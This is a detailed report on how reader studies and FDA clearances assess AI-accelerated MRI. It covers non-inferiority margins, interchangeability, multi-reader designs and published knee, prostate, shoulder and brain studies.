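These figures assume the new protocol is exactly as good as the old one. If it is really 1 point worse, only 4 points of the 5-point margin remain, and the study needs about 490 diseased patients.

Suppose the study finds 31 discordant readings among the 314. If the reader found 17 of these cancers only on the old scan and 14 only on the new one, the loss is 1.0 point and the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.4, so the new protocol passes. If the split is 19 to 12, the loss is 2.2 points and the interval reaches 5.7, so the new protocol fails. In both cases, the result of an ordinary significance test would be "no significant difference".

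The margin should be based on the harm of a missed diagnosis, although a wide margin is tempting because it sharply reduces the required sample size. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* used a margin of 10 points of AUROC as the largest acceptable loss in exchange for a shorter scan without contrast agent. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a margin of 5 points for sensitivity and specificity. A learned pattern that saves one minute should have a smaller margin than a protocol that spares patients an injection.

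Comparing patient outcomes requires far larger studies, because most missed findings don't change what happens to the patient. If 2 per cent of patients come to harm after the standard protocol, a randomised trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to rule out a rise of 1 percentage point.

### Interchangeability

Often no one knows for certain which patients have the disease. Interchangeability avoids this problem by using the disagreement that already exists between radiologists as the yardstick. For two different readers $j$ and $k$, the excess disagreement is

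$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{new}_j \neq \text{old}_k) - \Pr(\text{old}_j \neq \text{old}_k).$$

The first term is how often two readers disagree when one uses the new protocol and the other uses the old one. The second is how often they disagree when both use the old one.

Suppose readers look for meniscus tears in 200 knees. Two readers who both use the old protocol disagree about 30 knees (15 per cent). When one of them switches to the new protocol, they disagree about 36 (18 per cent), so the increase in disagreement, $\gamma$, is 3 percentage points. If they disagree about 20 of the same knees in both comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for $\gamma$ runs from about −2 to 8 points. The study would then show that the protocols are interchangeable if the margin was 10 points, but not if it was 5.

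Researchers usually calculate the interval by bootstrapping. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* resampled its patients at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and recalculated $\gamma$ each time.

High agreement between two methods is not enough to show that they are equivalent, because the standard method may agree with itself even more often. In *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, a semi-automated method for sizing heart valves on CT chose the same size as an expert's manual measurement 87.6 per cent of the time. But the expert's two manual measurements matched in 103 of 109 patients, or 94.5 per cent. Switching methods would therefore add about 7 percentage points of disagreement, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.2.

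Readers usually agree more with their own earlier readings than with a colleague's. Comparing the agreement between one reader's fast and standard readings with the agreement between colleagues is therefore a lenient test. A stricter benchmark is how well the same reader agrees with themselves when reading the same standard scan twice. *Ultra‐fast MRI for dementia diagnosis and treatment eligibility* used both benchmarks.

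Interchangeability has three weaknesses that matter for fast MRI:

- It can miss the loss of a rare finding. If four of the 200 knees have a fracture that every reader sees on the old scan, and the new scan hides all four, disagreement rises by only 2 points. The protocol would pass with a 5-point margin although it shows no fractures at all.
- Inconsistent readers make the test easier to pass. If they are close to guessing on the old protocol, a worse protocol can hardly make them disagree more.
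- A better protocol can fail, because readers who find lesions that the old scan missed will disagree with readers who used the old scan.

*Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images* included 40 patients, none of whom had a fracture or a tear of the posterior cruciate ligament, so the researchers couldn't test interchangeability for either injury. They based their 10-point margin on a sample-size calculation. One network passed the interchangeability test for the common injuries even though readers rated its images poor or non-diagnostic 40 per cent of the time.

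Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021) argue in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* that a study has to show interchangeability for every type of information the old protocol provides. In the spine, this includes bone marrow disease as well as worn discs. They add that a result from one sequence on one scanner may not hold for other sequences or scanners.

### Why readers are a sample too

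A study with one radiologist shows only how that radiologist performs. To draw conclusions about radiologists in general, researchers use a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design, in which several readers interpret the same cases. Gallas (2022) explains in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* that the analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases, so that the results apply to the wider populations of readers and patients.

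If $J$ readers all read both scans of $n$ diseased patients, the variance of the average loss in sensitivity is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{Jn}.$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ measures how much the loss differs between readers. The loss also varies between cases, partly in ways that all readers share ($\sigma_C^2$) and partly in ways that they don't ($\sigma_E^2$).

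Suppose the loss varies between readers with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the earlier discordance of 0.10 splits into $\sigma_C^2$ = 0.04 and $\sigma_E^2$ = 0.06. For a 5-point margin, the standard error must be below about 1.8 points. With one reader, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, no matter how many patients the study scans. With six readers, the study would need about 200 diseased patients, or slightly more if the analysis accounts for the small number of readers. Adding readers reduces the number of patients needed, but only up to a point, because $\sigma_C^2/n$ doesn't shrink with more readers.

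*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study. Software by Hillis and Schartz (2018) calculates how many readers and cases a study needs to detect a difference, and *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* adapts the calculation to non-inferiority.

Using several readers doesn't help if the analysis treats them as the only readers of interest. Van Lohuizen and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the patients but keeping the same eight radiologists. The intervals show how much the results might change with other patients, but not with other radiologists.

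In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every case with every protocol. With 120 patients and three acceleration factors, each reader would make 360 readings. Van Lohuizen and colleagues instead used a split-plot design, dividing the cases and readers into three groups so that each reader made 120 readings.

### What counts as the truth

Sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard that doesn't depend on either protocol. Using the old scan as the reference distorts the new scan's measured accuracy in two opposite ways. Omoumi and Obuchowski point out that both scans often produce the same errors, which are then counted as correct and greatly inflate the new scan's accuracy. When the scans disagree, the new one is always counted as wrong, even if it was right.

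The old scan can be a poor reference. According to a study abstract on the Stanford Health Care website, conventional knee MRI had a sensitivity of 33 per cent for the mildest cartilage lesions when compared with arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks into the joint with a camera. A new protocol that missed exactly the same two thirds of lesions would have a measured sensitivity of 100 per cent if the old scan were the reference.

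Surgery and biopsy are better references, but only some patients have them, usually because the original scan showed something suspicious. In the study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, 25 of the 120 patients had significant cancer confirmed by biopsy. For 71 of the other 95, the evidence against cancer was a low suspicion score on the original scan. If that scan missed a cancer in one of these 71 patients and a reader spotted it on the fast scan, the analysis would count a false alarm. Surgery can also be an incomplete reference. Omoumi and Obuchowski note that spine surgeons usually can't assess the bone marrow.

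Follow-up can establish the diagnosis in patients who had no operation. The breast-screening study waited 39 months before deciding who had cancer. A practical MRI study would use surgery or biopsy results where patients have them, and at least a year or two of records for everyone else. The doctors who decide the true diagnosis should not also be the study's readers. Agreement between readers can't replace an independent diagnosis. In *Feasibility of AI-assisted compressed sensing protocols in knee MR imaging*, readers agreed well on a two-minute protocol even though they found fewer abnormalities with it.

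### Reading sessions and case mix

A radiologist who remembers a tear from the standard scan will look for it on the fast one. Radiologists should therefore read a patient's two scans in separate sessions, with a gap between them called the washout period. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), written for software that detects lesions, recommends at least four weeks. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found washout periods ranging from one week to six months, and some studies had none.

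Half the cases should appear first with the old protocol and half with the new, so that practice and fatigue affect both equally. Within a session, cases from both protocols should come in random order. Readers shouldn't know which protocol they are looking at, which is difficult if one protocol's images have a recognisable look. A simple way to check the blinding is to ask readers to guess the protocol after each case. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

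Real patient populations contain few serious abnormalities, so researchers often add diseased cases to reduce the number of patients they need. With 314 diseased and 314 healthy patients, for example, a study needs 628 patients instead of about 1,050. But readers who notice that half the cases are abnormal may become quicker to report disease. Adding only large, obvious lesions would also make both protocols look equally good. A study of a learned pattern should include many small and faint lesions, because the pattern is most likely to lose those. Researchers should pick these cases by diagnosis, without looking at the new protocol's images.

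### Extra requirements for a learned pattern

Most reader studies of accelerated MRI test a reconstruction network on a conventional sampling pattern, so researchers can sometimes simulate the accelerated scan by deleting data from old scans. A learned pattern has to run on the scanner, because a simulated scan doesn't reproduce the timing of a real one.

Each patient should have both scans in one visit, in random order. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*, scanned all 170 patients with the conventional protocol first and the fast one second. Patients may be more restless by the second scan, which would probably have put the fast protocol at a disadvantage. In studies that use a contrast agent, a fixed order could favour either protocol.

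The study must also separate the effect of the sampling pattern from that of the reconstruction. LOUPE's mask lost its advantage with one compressed-sensing method, and a more recent test found an even larger dependence on the reconstruction. In *One Evaluation, Any Operating Point* (2026), a learned mask at R = 4 scored 4.64 dB higher than the protocol's variable-density mask when the reconstruction forced the image to match the measured data, but 1.74 dB lower with a network that lacked this step.

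A two-by-two design, like the one in Fessler's BJORK simulations, gives each part its own comparison:

| | Conventional reconstruction | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed pattern | A | B |
| Learned pattern, same scan time | C | D |

The difference between B and D is the effect of the pattern when a network reconstructs the images, and the difference between A and C is its effect without a network. If these effects differ, the pattern's benefit depends on the reconstruction. The network in B must be trained separately on the hand-designed pattern, or the comparison will favour D.

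The design needs only two fast scans per patient, because software can reconstruct the data from each scan twice. A third scan with the standard clinical protocol would show whether D can replace current practice. Comparing only the standard scan with D would be enough to decide whether to adopt the whole package. But if readers missed more lesions with D, the researchers wouldn't know whether to change the pattern or the network.

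## What have reader studies of accelerated MRI found?

Most reader studies of fast MRI combine an AI reconstruction with a conventional sampling pattern. The best of them found no large loss of diagnostic performance at about twice the usual clinical speed. Reader studies of learned sampling patterns are much rarer, and in the clearest example, readers rated only image quality.

### Ratings of a learned pattern

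That example is Gautam and colleagues' test of scan-adaptive heart films, in which the adaptive masks got the highest ratings at R = 8. Two cardiovascular radiologists rated films from several of the test slices, in random order and without knowing the mask or the reconstruction method. The test set held only four people, with 13 slices each. If a pattern spoiled the scans of half of all patients, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all four people's scans came out well.

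The fast scan was simulated. The scanner had skipped every second line outside the centre of k-space, and software then deleted more lines until 30 of 240 remained. The adaptive masks could therefore include only lines the scanner had already measured.

The radiologists rated features such as the sharpness of the heart's inner border and the visibility of small muscles inside the chamber, but did not judge whether the patient had a disease. The paper's text lists overall diagnostic confidence as the sixth criterion, but its chart of the results shows apparent signal-to-noise ratio instead. Doctors use these films to measure how well the heart pumps and to spot parts of the wall that move abnormally, so a diagnostic test would have readers do both with each sampling pattern.

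The radiologists compared the adaptive masks with two fairly weak alternatives, evenly spaced lines and a random variable-density pattern. VISTA, a hand-designed pattern that varies the lines over time, is stronger, but the team could not simulate it because the hospital data were incomplete. On a public collection of complete heart scans at R = 8, the adaptive masks beat the random pattern by 2.3 dB with the team's own network, but VISTA by only 0.7 dB. With another network, CTFNet, VISTA beat the adaptive masks by 0.8 dB.

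There may be other reader studies of learned patterns, since such tests often appear at the end of engineering papers. But there seems to be no published study in which patients were actually scanned with a learned pattern and radiologists made diagnoses from the images.

### Knee scans at twice the clinical speed

The evidence for AI reconstruction with conventional patterns is strongest in the knee. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) deleted data from the scans of 108 patients to simulate a net 3.49-fold acceleration. Their hospital's standard protocol already skipped about half the lines, so the accelerated scan would have been only 1.88 times as fast as normal. Six readers looked for torn ligaments and other internal damage on both sets of images. Replacing the standard images with the accelerated ones would have led to conflicting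 opinions at most 4 per cent of the time for any feature, and all six readers preferred the quality of the accelerated images.

Both sets came from the same scan, so the knee was in the same position and any movement affected both. Johnson and colleagues removed this advantage by running the fast protocol on the scanner. They trained a network on 298 knee examinations, then scanned 170 patients referred for knee MRI. The fast protocol skipped lines at R = 4 and the standard one at R = 2. The fast protocol took an average of 5 minutes 33 seconds instead of 9 minutes 56 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*.

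Six musculoskeletal radiologists scored the likelihood of each abnormality on a four-point scale. The two protocols were interchangeable for detecting abnormalities, and the fast images scored higher on average for quality. Johnson told CAI2R that a real fast scan often gives better images than one simulated by deleting data from a slow scan, because the patient has less time to move. Simulation can therefore understate the quality of a fast scan as well as overstate it.

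The study's size limited how small a loss it could detect. Its 170 patients had 615 abnormal findings in 19 categories. Tears of the medial meniscus (the cartilage pad on the inner side of the knee) affected 64 patients, and damage to the kneecap cartilage affected 85. The other 17 categories averaged 27 findings each. Under the assumptions of the six-reader example in the previous section, a study with 64 tears could usually rule out a loss of about 8 points of sensitivity, but one with 27 findings could rule out only losses of about 12 points or more. Johnson and colleagues tested interchangeability, not sensitivity, but having few findings limits both kinds of test.

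Smaller knee studies also found good agreement, though it was lowest for cartilage. In *Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction*, three radiologists read standard and accelerated scans of 60 people at 1.5 and 3 tesla. Kappa, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.92 to 1.00 for internal damage but as low as 0.58 for cartilage defects.

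In *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on scanners from Philips, Siemens and GE. Three radiologists read both sets of images and detected lesions comparably well on the fast scans, which were 41 per cent shorter. The paper reports two errors, both cartilage lesions given the wrong grade. With only 15 patients per scanner, the study was too small to tell whether the software worked equally well on all three. The software's manufacturer funded the study, though the researchers controlled the data.

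### How large a loss could the prostate study have missed?

The 2026 study by van Lohuizen and colleagues is a harder test because the radiologists had to detect cancer, and biopsies confirmed the positive cases. Eight experienced radiologists read scans from 120 consecutive patients, 25 of whom had significant cancer. The table shows the results for T2-weighted images read on their own. A positive loss means the fast scan did worse.

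| Scan | Scan time (min:s) | AUROC | Published loss against R = 1 (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 3:18 to 8:40 | 0.86 | – |
| R = 3 | 1:06 to 2:53 | 0.82 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) |
| R = 6 | 0:33 to 1:27 | 0.80 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) |

If the largest acceptable loss is 0.05, neither fast scan passes a non-inferiority test, because both intervals extend well beyond that margin. Neither would pass even with the generous 0.10 margin that another prostate study used. The intervals make losses above 0.10 at R = 3 and above 0.12 at R = 6 unlikely. They also include zero and small gains, so the study did not show that the fast scans are worse.

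Subtracting the average AUROCs gives losses of 0.04 and 0.06, each 0.02 larger than the published figure. If the larger losses are right and the intervals keep their width, the upper limits become 0.12 and 0.145.

Testing the 0.05 margin at R = 6 with the same readers would take about six times as many patients, or roughly 700 men, including about 150 with significant cancer. The interval is 0.17 wide, so the standard error is about 0.043. If the two scans are truly equal, an 80 per cent chance of meeting the margin requires a standard error of 0.018.

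The radiologists' image-quality ratings moved in the opposite direction from their AUROCs, so a study that measured only image quality would have reported success at both speeds. They rated the R = 3 images sharper and less noisy than the standard ones, and the R = 6 images about equal to them. Agreement between readers on the T2-weighted images fell at R = 6 in all three groups of radiologists, by 0.07, 0.13 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

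The loss was smaller when the radiologists could also see diffusion-weighted images, which often make prostate cancer stand out. The AUROC was 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 at the three speeds, and sensitivity was 97 per cent at each. But the diffusion scans were not accelerated and could make up for what the T2-weighted images lost, so this result does not extend to an examination in which every scan is accelerated.

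### Which lesions fade first?

In the shoulder, faster scanning reduced the detection of partial tears first. Foti, Spoto and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, scanned 88 patients with a standard protocol and with two AI-reconstructed versions that took half and a quarter of the time. Four radiologists read the fast scans, and each found all 24 cases of bone marrow oedema (fluid in the bone) at both speeds. Of the 58 tears of the rotator cuff (the tendons around the shoulder joint), each reader found 98 to 100 per cent at twofold acceleration and 95 to 98 per cent at fourfold.

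The readers' median confidence in partial tears, on a four-point scale, fell from 3.8 on the standard scan to 3.6 at twofold acceleration and 3.3 at fourfold. For complete tears it fell from 3.9 to 3.6 at fourfold, which was not a statistically significant difference. One partial tear near the tendon's attachment was clear on the standard scan but so faint at fourfold that a radiologist could miss it.

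The accuracy figures are probably too high. The two most experienced of the four readers had set the correct answers by interpreting the standard scans together, so they were partly being compared with themselves. This could also explain why they lost less accuracy at fourfold acceleration, which the paper suggests may be due to their expertise. The published figures are also inconsistent. The AUROC for rotator cuff tears at fourfold acceleration is 0.90, but readers with at least 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity must have an AUROC of at least 0.94, so the figures cannot all describe the same readings.

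Mai and colleagues compared two-minute and ten-minute brain protocols in patients from the emergency department and the wards. The protocols led to different main diagnoses in one of 66 cases, which involved a possible small infarct. The two neuroradiologists preferred the ten-minute protocol for noise and geometric distortion, but rated overall diagnostic quality the same.

The infarct was a tiny spot on the diffusion scan, thinner than one slice. The slices were 5 mm thick in the fast protocol and 4 mm in the slow one. When a lesion is thinner than the slice, its signal mixes with that of the normal tissue around it, so going from 4 to 5 mm reduces its contrast by a fifth. Part of the effect may therefore not be due to the AI reconstruction. The diffusion scan was also accelerated, unlike in the prostate study, so there was no slower version to help.

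One disagreement in 66 is a rate of 1.5 per cent, and the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 8 per cent. The rate among patients with small infarcts could be far higher, depending on how many of the 66 had one. If only two did, for example, the fast protocol made the infarct harder to see in half of them.

Radmanesh and colleagues tested how far brain MRI can be accelerated before the images become unusable. They simulated accelerations of up to 100-fold and had neuroradiologists judge the images. At up to 14-fold acceleration, 65 of 69 image volumes were sufficient for potential screening use, but the limit for full diagnostic quality was lower.

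The readers' chosen limits differed by an average of 0.7 acceleration steps (for example, 4.0 against 4.7) at one of the two quality levels, and by 5.4 at the other. The limits also reflect how good the images looked, which does not guarantee that small lesions were preserved.

Johnson doubts that a radiologist could diagnose a small meniscal tear at tenfold acceleration, because the scan would contain too little data. In the CAI2R interview, she thought tenfold acceleration might work for screening, for larger abnormalities, or when a computer reads the scan.

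### Two readers, two verdicts

*Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training* is one of the larger brain studies, with 80 patients. The standard scans already skipped about half of the lines. The researchers deleted half of the remaining ones, for a total R of about 4, and filled the gaps with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. One of the two neuroradiologists scored all 80 patients' images on a five-point scale, but the other had time for only 21 patients.

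| Score | First reader, standard | First reader, fast | Second reader, standard | Second reader, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Grey matter | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Overall image quality | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The two readers' average scores moved in opposite directions, and agreement between them ranged from poor to fair. The second reader scored only 21 patients, which gives little power to detect any difference other than the one in signal-to-noise ratio. A pooled average would mostly reflect the first reader, who scored almost four times as many patients.

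The study's scores cover image quality and how clearly normal brain structures appear, but not whether the radiologists found the stroke, which is the reason these patients were scanned. The finding that the fast images were "comparable" therefore gives little information about missed strokes.

### Risk of bias in 57 reader studies

Mai and colleagues assessed the risk of bias in 57 reader studies of brain MRI. Three reviewers used QUADAS-2, a standard tool with four domains for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy.

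| Domain | Low risk | Unclear | High risk | Typical reason for a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | 15 | 19 | 23 | Researchers hand-picked patients or added diseased ones |
| Test under study | 26 | 9 | 22 | Readers could see the reference images, or researchers tuned the method on them |
| Reference standard | 26 | 15 | 16 | The standard images also defined the correct diagnosis |
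| Flow and timing | 45 | 7 | 5 | Not stated |

Only about a quarter of the studies in the brain MRI review had a low risk of bias in how they chose their patients. The review doesn't include the shoulder study, but that study has the same reference-standard problem that led to many of the review's high risk-of-bias ratings.

Many studies did well on flow and timing because they did not run the fast scan, so the good result offers limited reassurance. This domain partly concerns the delay between the test and the reference, during which a patient's condition could change. Retrospective undersampling makes both images from the same data, so there is no delay.

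Mai and colleagues also rated how well each study fitted their review question. They had high concern about the patients in 17 of the 57 studies, mostly because the patients were healthy volunteers or had no lesions. They had high concern about the method in 23, because it did something other than reconstruct images from undersampled k-space. These counts are approximate, since the three reviewers agreed only fairly well on the 18 studies that were hardest to rate.

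Reader studies are also scarce at the accelerations where learned patterns could help most. Of the 14 brain studies in the review that reported an acceleration of 8 or more, only five included any reader assessment. Across all accelerations, the share of studies with readers fell from 32 to 18 per cent as the field grew, and has since risen to 21 per cent.

### What carries over to a new sampling pattern?

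"Accelerated" has meant quite different things in these studies, and some of them barely tested missing k-space data at all.

| Study | Patients | Readers | What made the scan faster | Fast scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, knee | 108 | 6 | Fewer lines | Simulated |
| Johnson and colleagues, knee | 170 | 6 | Fewer lines | Real |
| Lee and colleagues, knee | 45 | 3 | Fewer lines or fewer repeats, depending on the scan | Real |
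| van Lohuizen and colleagues, prostate, R = 3 | 120 | 8 | One measurement of each line instead of three | Simulated |
| van Lohuizen and colleagues, prostate, R = 6 | 120 | 8 | The same, with half as many lines | Simulated |
| Foti and colleagues, shoulder | 88 | 4 | The manufacturer's undersampling | Real |
| *Accelerating Stroke MRI*, brain | 80 (21 for the second reader) | 2 | Half as many lines | Simulated |

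The prostate scan at R = 3 was faster than the standard scan because it measured each line once instead of averaging three measurements, which makes the data noisier by a factor of about 1.7. It skipped no more lines than the standard scan did, so the result shows how well a network handles noise rather than how well it fills in skipped lines, which is the problem a sampling pattern changes.

Lee and colleagues used software that cleans up finished images from the scanner and has no access to the raw data. A good result with it therefore does not show whether the sampling pattern made the gaps in that data easy or hard to fill. A learned pattern could also leave artefacts that were absent from the software's training data.

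The knee results provide a baseline for learned patterns. A conventional pattern with AI reconstruction already shortens the knee examination to about five and a half minutes. If a learned pattern allowed R = 6 instead of 4 with equal diagnostic performance, it would save at most another 1 minute 51 seconds. The saving would be more than six minutes compared with the old ten-minute protocol, but the hospital could get most of that without changing the pattern.

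Some findings about lesions probably carry over too, at least to a fixed line mask at a similar R with a retrained network. The learned and hand-designed masks in the SUNO tests had the same number of central lines, so oedema and other large abnormalities should look much the same with either. The masks differ in the outer lines, which matter most for findings such as the edge of a partial tear or a shallow cartilage defect. Readers also had the most trouble with these findings when scans used conventional patterns. This argument is physical and has not been tested with readers, but it suggests which lesions a new study should include.

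Reader ratings of one network's images do not carry over to another network. In *Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images*, the network whose images readers often rated poor had only three layers. With a 15-layer network and the same patients, also at sixfold acceleration, the images were acceptable or excellent in 95 per cent of readings. A new sampling pattern normally requires retraining the network, which can change the mistakes it makes even if its design stays the same.

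Diffusion models like the one in the stroke study are a partial exception. They learn what images look like separately from how the scanner samples k-space, so the same trained model can work with different patterns. That would make it easier to compare two patterns without also comparing two networks. But how strongly the model should follow the measured data depended on R, so this setting would need tuning for each pattern. The model also took about 45 seconds per slice, and the readers only saw images from evenly spaced lines.

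Scan-adaptive patterns need more evidence than fixed ones. Johnson and colleagues tested one protocol on 170 patients, but an adaptive method might use a different mask for almost every patient, so a study of the same size would test each mask only once or twice. The adaptive method for heart films chooses from a collection of masks from 130 training slices, and its test on four people could have used only a fraction of them. The method always picks the closest match, even for a patient who resembles nobody in the collection.

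Unusual patients are also a weak point for the reconstruction network. Johnson's training data included no knees with metal, and she expected her network to do worse on such cases. A study of an adaptive pattern should therefore deliberately include patients with implants, previous surgery or rare anatomy and report their results separately, because a consecutive series may include too few of them to affect the average.

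## How do regulators judge an AI-designed acquisition?

To sell a faster MRI scan in the United States, a company has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The evidence is usually measurements on test objects, sample images and sometimes ratings from a few radiologists. The company doesn't have to run reader studies like those for the knee and prostate. None of the four recent clearances compared below reports how accurately radiologists diagnosed disease against an independent reference, or mentions a learned sampling pattern.

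### The 510(k) route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. MRI scanners are in the middle one, class II, under 21 CFR 892.1000. Before selling one, a company sends the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The company names a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and argues that its device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. Technical differences are acceptable if they raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the company has data showing that the new device performs as well. Premarket approval, the route for most class III devices, is much more demanding and normally requires clinical trials.

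FDA's *Submission of Premarket Notifications for Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2023) recommends that companies describe the contrast, k-space trajectory and reconstruction method for every pulse sequence, though a company can propose another approach. The FDA's examples of a trajectory are "spiral" and "Cartesian", so a company could describe both a learned line mask and an evenly spaced one as "Cartesian".

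The FDA also asks for bench tests of signal-to-noise ratio, geometric distortion, uniformity, slice thickness and spatial resolution, and the company sets the pass marks in advance. Industry standards specify how to make many of these measurements but not what results are good enough, so the FDA judges the pass marks case by case.

These tests suit conventional reconstruction better than neural networks. The resolution test uses a high-contrast phantom, and a network can reproduce sharp black-and-white bars while losing a faint lesion. The lines-and-dots study by Yu and colleagues at the FDA addresses part of this gap, but the 2023 guidance doesn't include such a test.

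A company may need to give the FDA very little clinical evidence. For a new system, the FDA asks for sample images from every pulse sequence, but the company can instead send a few representative images and a statement from a US board-certified radiologist that the images are good enough for diagnosis. The FDA sets no minimum number of patients and doesn't ask for a comparison with surgery or biopsy.

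A company needs more evidence when it makes a claim about a specific disease. The FDA accepts a "Pediatric Brain" protocol under a general indication, but would probably treat "Pediatric Epilepsy Foci identification" as a new indication, and it believes that such claims often need clinical studies. A company that sold a task-driven pattern as a faster knee scan might need only images and bench tests, but it would probably need a study of diagnostic accuracy if it sold the same pattern for detecting meniscus tears.

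### Heating, nerve stimulation and noise

A new sequence must also stay within physical safety limits, most of which come from the international standard IEC 60601-2-33. Radio pulses warm the body, and the usual measure of this exposure is the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The whole-body limit is 2 watts per kilogram in the scanner's normal mode and 4 in a mode that requires medical supervision. The head limit is 3.2.

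Skipping lines doesn't raise SAR by itself. If the radio pulses and the interval between excitations stay the same, a scan at R = 4 delivers the same power for a quarter of the time. SAR rises if the designer also shortens the interval. Cutting it from 4 seconds to 2 doubles the average power.

Learned curves are more likely to run into the limits on nerve stimulation. The magnetic field at a point changes at a rate equal to the slew rate times the distance from the centre of the magnet. At BJORK's cap of 150 T/m/s, the field 20 cm from the centre changes at 150 × 0.2 = 30 tesla per second. If a gradient system can exceed 20 tesla per second, the FDA asks for a study of at least 11 volunteers to find the levels at which stimulation becomes noticeable and painful. The manufacturer runs this study for the gradient system, so a new curve on a cleared scanner can use the existing thresholds if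 the scanner's safety software checks the actual waveform.

Gradient switching also causes the noise of an MRI scan. If the noise can exceed 99 decibels (A-weighted), the user manual should specify the hearing protection patients need. A learned curve that swings back and forth at a steady rate might excite a mechanical resonance in the scanner, so its noise needs measuring too.

### Four recent clearances

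| Product and date of clearance | Sampling | Main comparison | Radiologists | Was diagnosis an endpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic DL, GE, June 2025 | Undersampled Cartesian, up to R = 12 | Parallel imaging with compressed sensing | Three in each of two studies | Only comments on visible disease |
| AIR Recon DL, GE, December 2025 | Conventional; the new part corrects repeated diffusion images | Earlier version and conventional correction | One | No |
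| SwiftMR, AIRS Medical, March 2026 | Whatever the scanner used | Images before processing | None reported | No |
| Swoop, Hyperfine, August 2026 | Not specified | Simpler reconstruction of the same data | Five | Only consistency between the two reconstructions |

Sonic DL is the closest of the four to AI-designed acquisition, because its network reconstructs images from very sparse data. The earlier version handled films of the beating heart. The 2025 clearance, K243667, added a network for 3D Cartesian scans of any body part. GE's summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes much more testing than the FDA's guidance requires.

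In the first reader study, three radiologists rated 120 image series from 54 people, 48 of them patients. GE concluded that the images were of diagnostic quality and that the radiologists' comments on disease agreed with those on conventional images, but it gave no figures for this agreement. The second study used 120 simulated cases from 30 complete brain scans. Scores fell gradually between R = 4 and R = 10 but stayed in the diagnostic range. Both studies used rating scales, so neither measured sensitivity or specificity.

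GE also used a model observer to test how well faint signals could be detected. Sonic DL at R = 8 performed about as well as parallel imaging at R = 4, and at R = 12 about as well as parallel imaging at R = 8. Detectability fell as acceleration rose, and GE warns doctors that small, low-contrast lesions may be harder to see at very high acceleration. It recommends R = 6 to 8 for the brain at 3 tesla, below the maximum of 12.

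Brain volume measurements showed a similar loss at the highest acceleration. GE used 15 complete scans to compare the volume of cortical grey matter with and without undersampling. The average difference was 3.2 mL at R = 4 and 9.1 mL (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 16.0 mL) at R = 12. The larger difference is roughly 2 per cent of an adult's cortical grey matter. GE considers the differences small, but a doctor tracking brain shrinkage would do well to use the same acceleration at each visit.

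The reader studies covered the brain, spine and limbs. For the abdomen, pelvis and breast, GE relied on sample images, other tests and published work, most of it conference abstracts. It still recommends R = 8 to 10 for the abdomen at 3 tesla.

AIR Recon DL, GE's other product, removes noise and ringing. The version that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as K252379 adds a network that corrects the phase of repeated diffusion images before averaging them. GE tested it by inserting small synthetic objects into the raw data from four brain scans. According to GE's summary, also on Innolitics, the objects kept about the same contrast and stood out better from the noise. One radiologist reviewed 34 datasets, including cases of prostate and liver cancer, and judged the quality excellent. Neither test measured how many cancers radiologists would find with and without the software.

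AIRS Medical's SwiftMR works on finished images and doesn't use k-space data, so the FDA cleared it as an image-processing system under 21 CFR 892.2050. In the summary that the FDA (2026) published for K253775, AIRS Medical lists two performance tests. At the lowest denoising level, the signal-to-noise ratio had to rise by at least 40 per cent in at least 90 per cent of the dataset. The measured width of a selected structure also had to shrink, and for the network itself a reduction of 0.13 per cent was enough.

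Averaging blocks of four pixels could double the signal-to-noise ratio, but the blurred image would fail the sharpness test. A network that removed a faint lesion as if it were noise could pass both the signal-to-noise and sharpness tests. The validation images came from scanners made by seven manufacturers, with scan times up to 50 per cent shorter than usual. The results don't show whether the software works with a learned sampling pattern.

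Hyperfine's Swoop is a portable head scanner with a very weak magnet, about 0.064 tesla. Its clearance, K262622, covers changes to the pulse sequences, including new scans with equal resolution in all directions. In the FDA's summary (2026), Hyperfine mentions "gridding", which moves off-grid measurements onto a regular grid, but doesn't specify the path through k-space.

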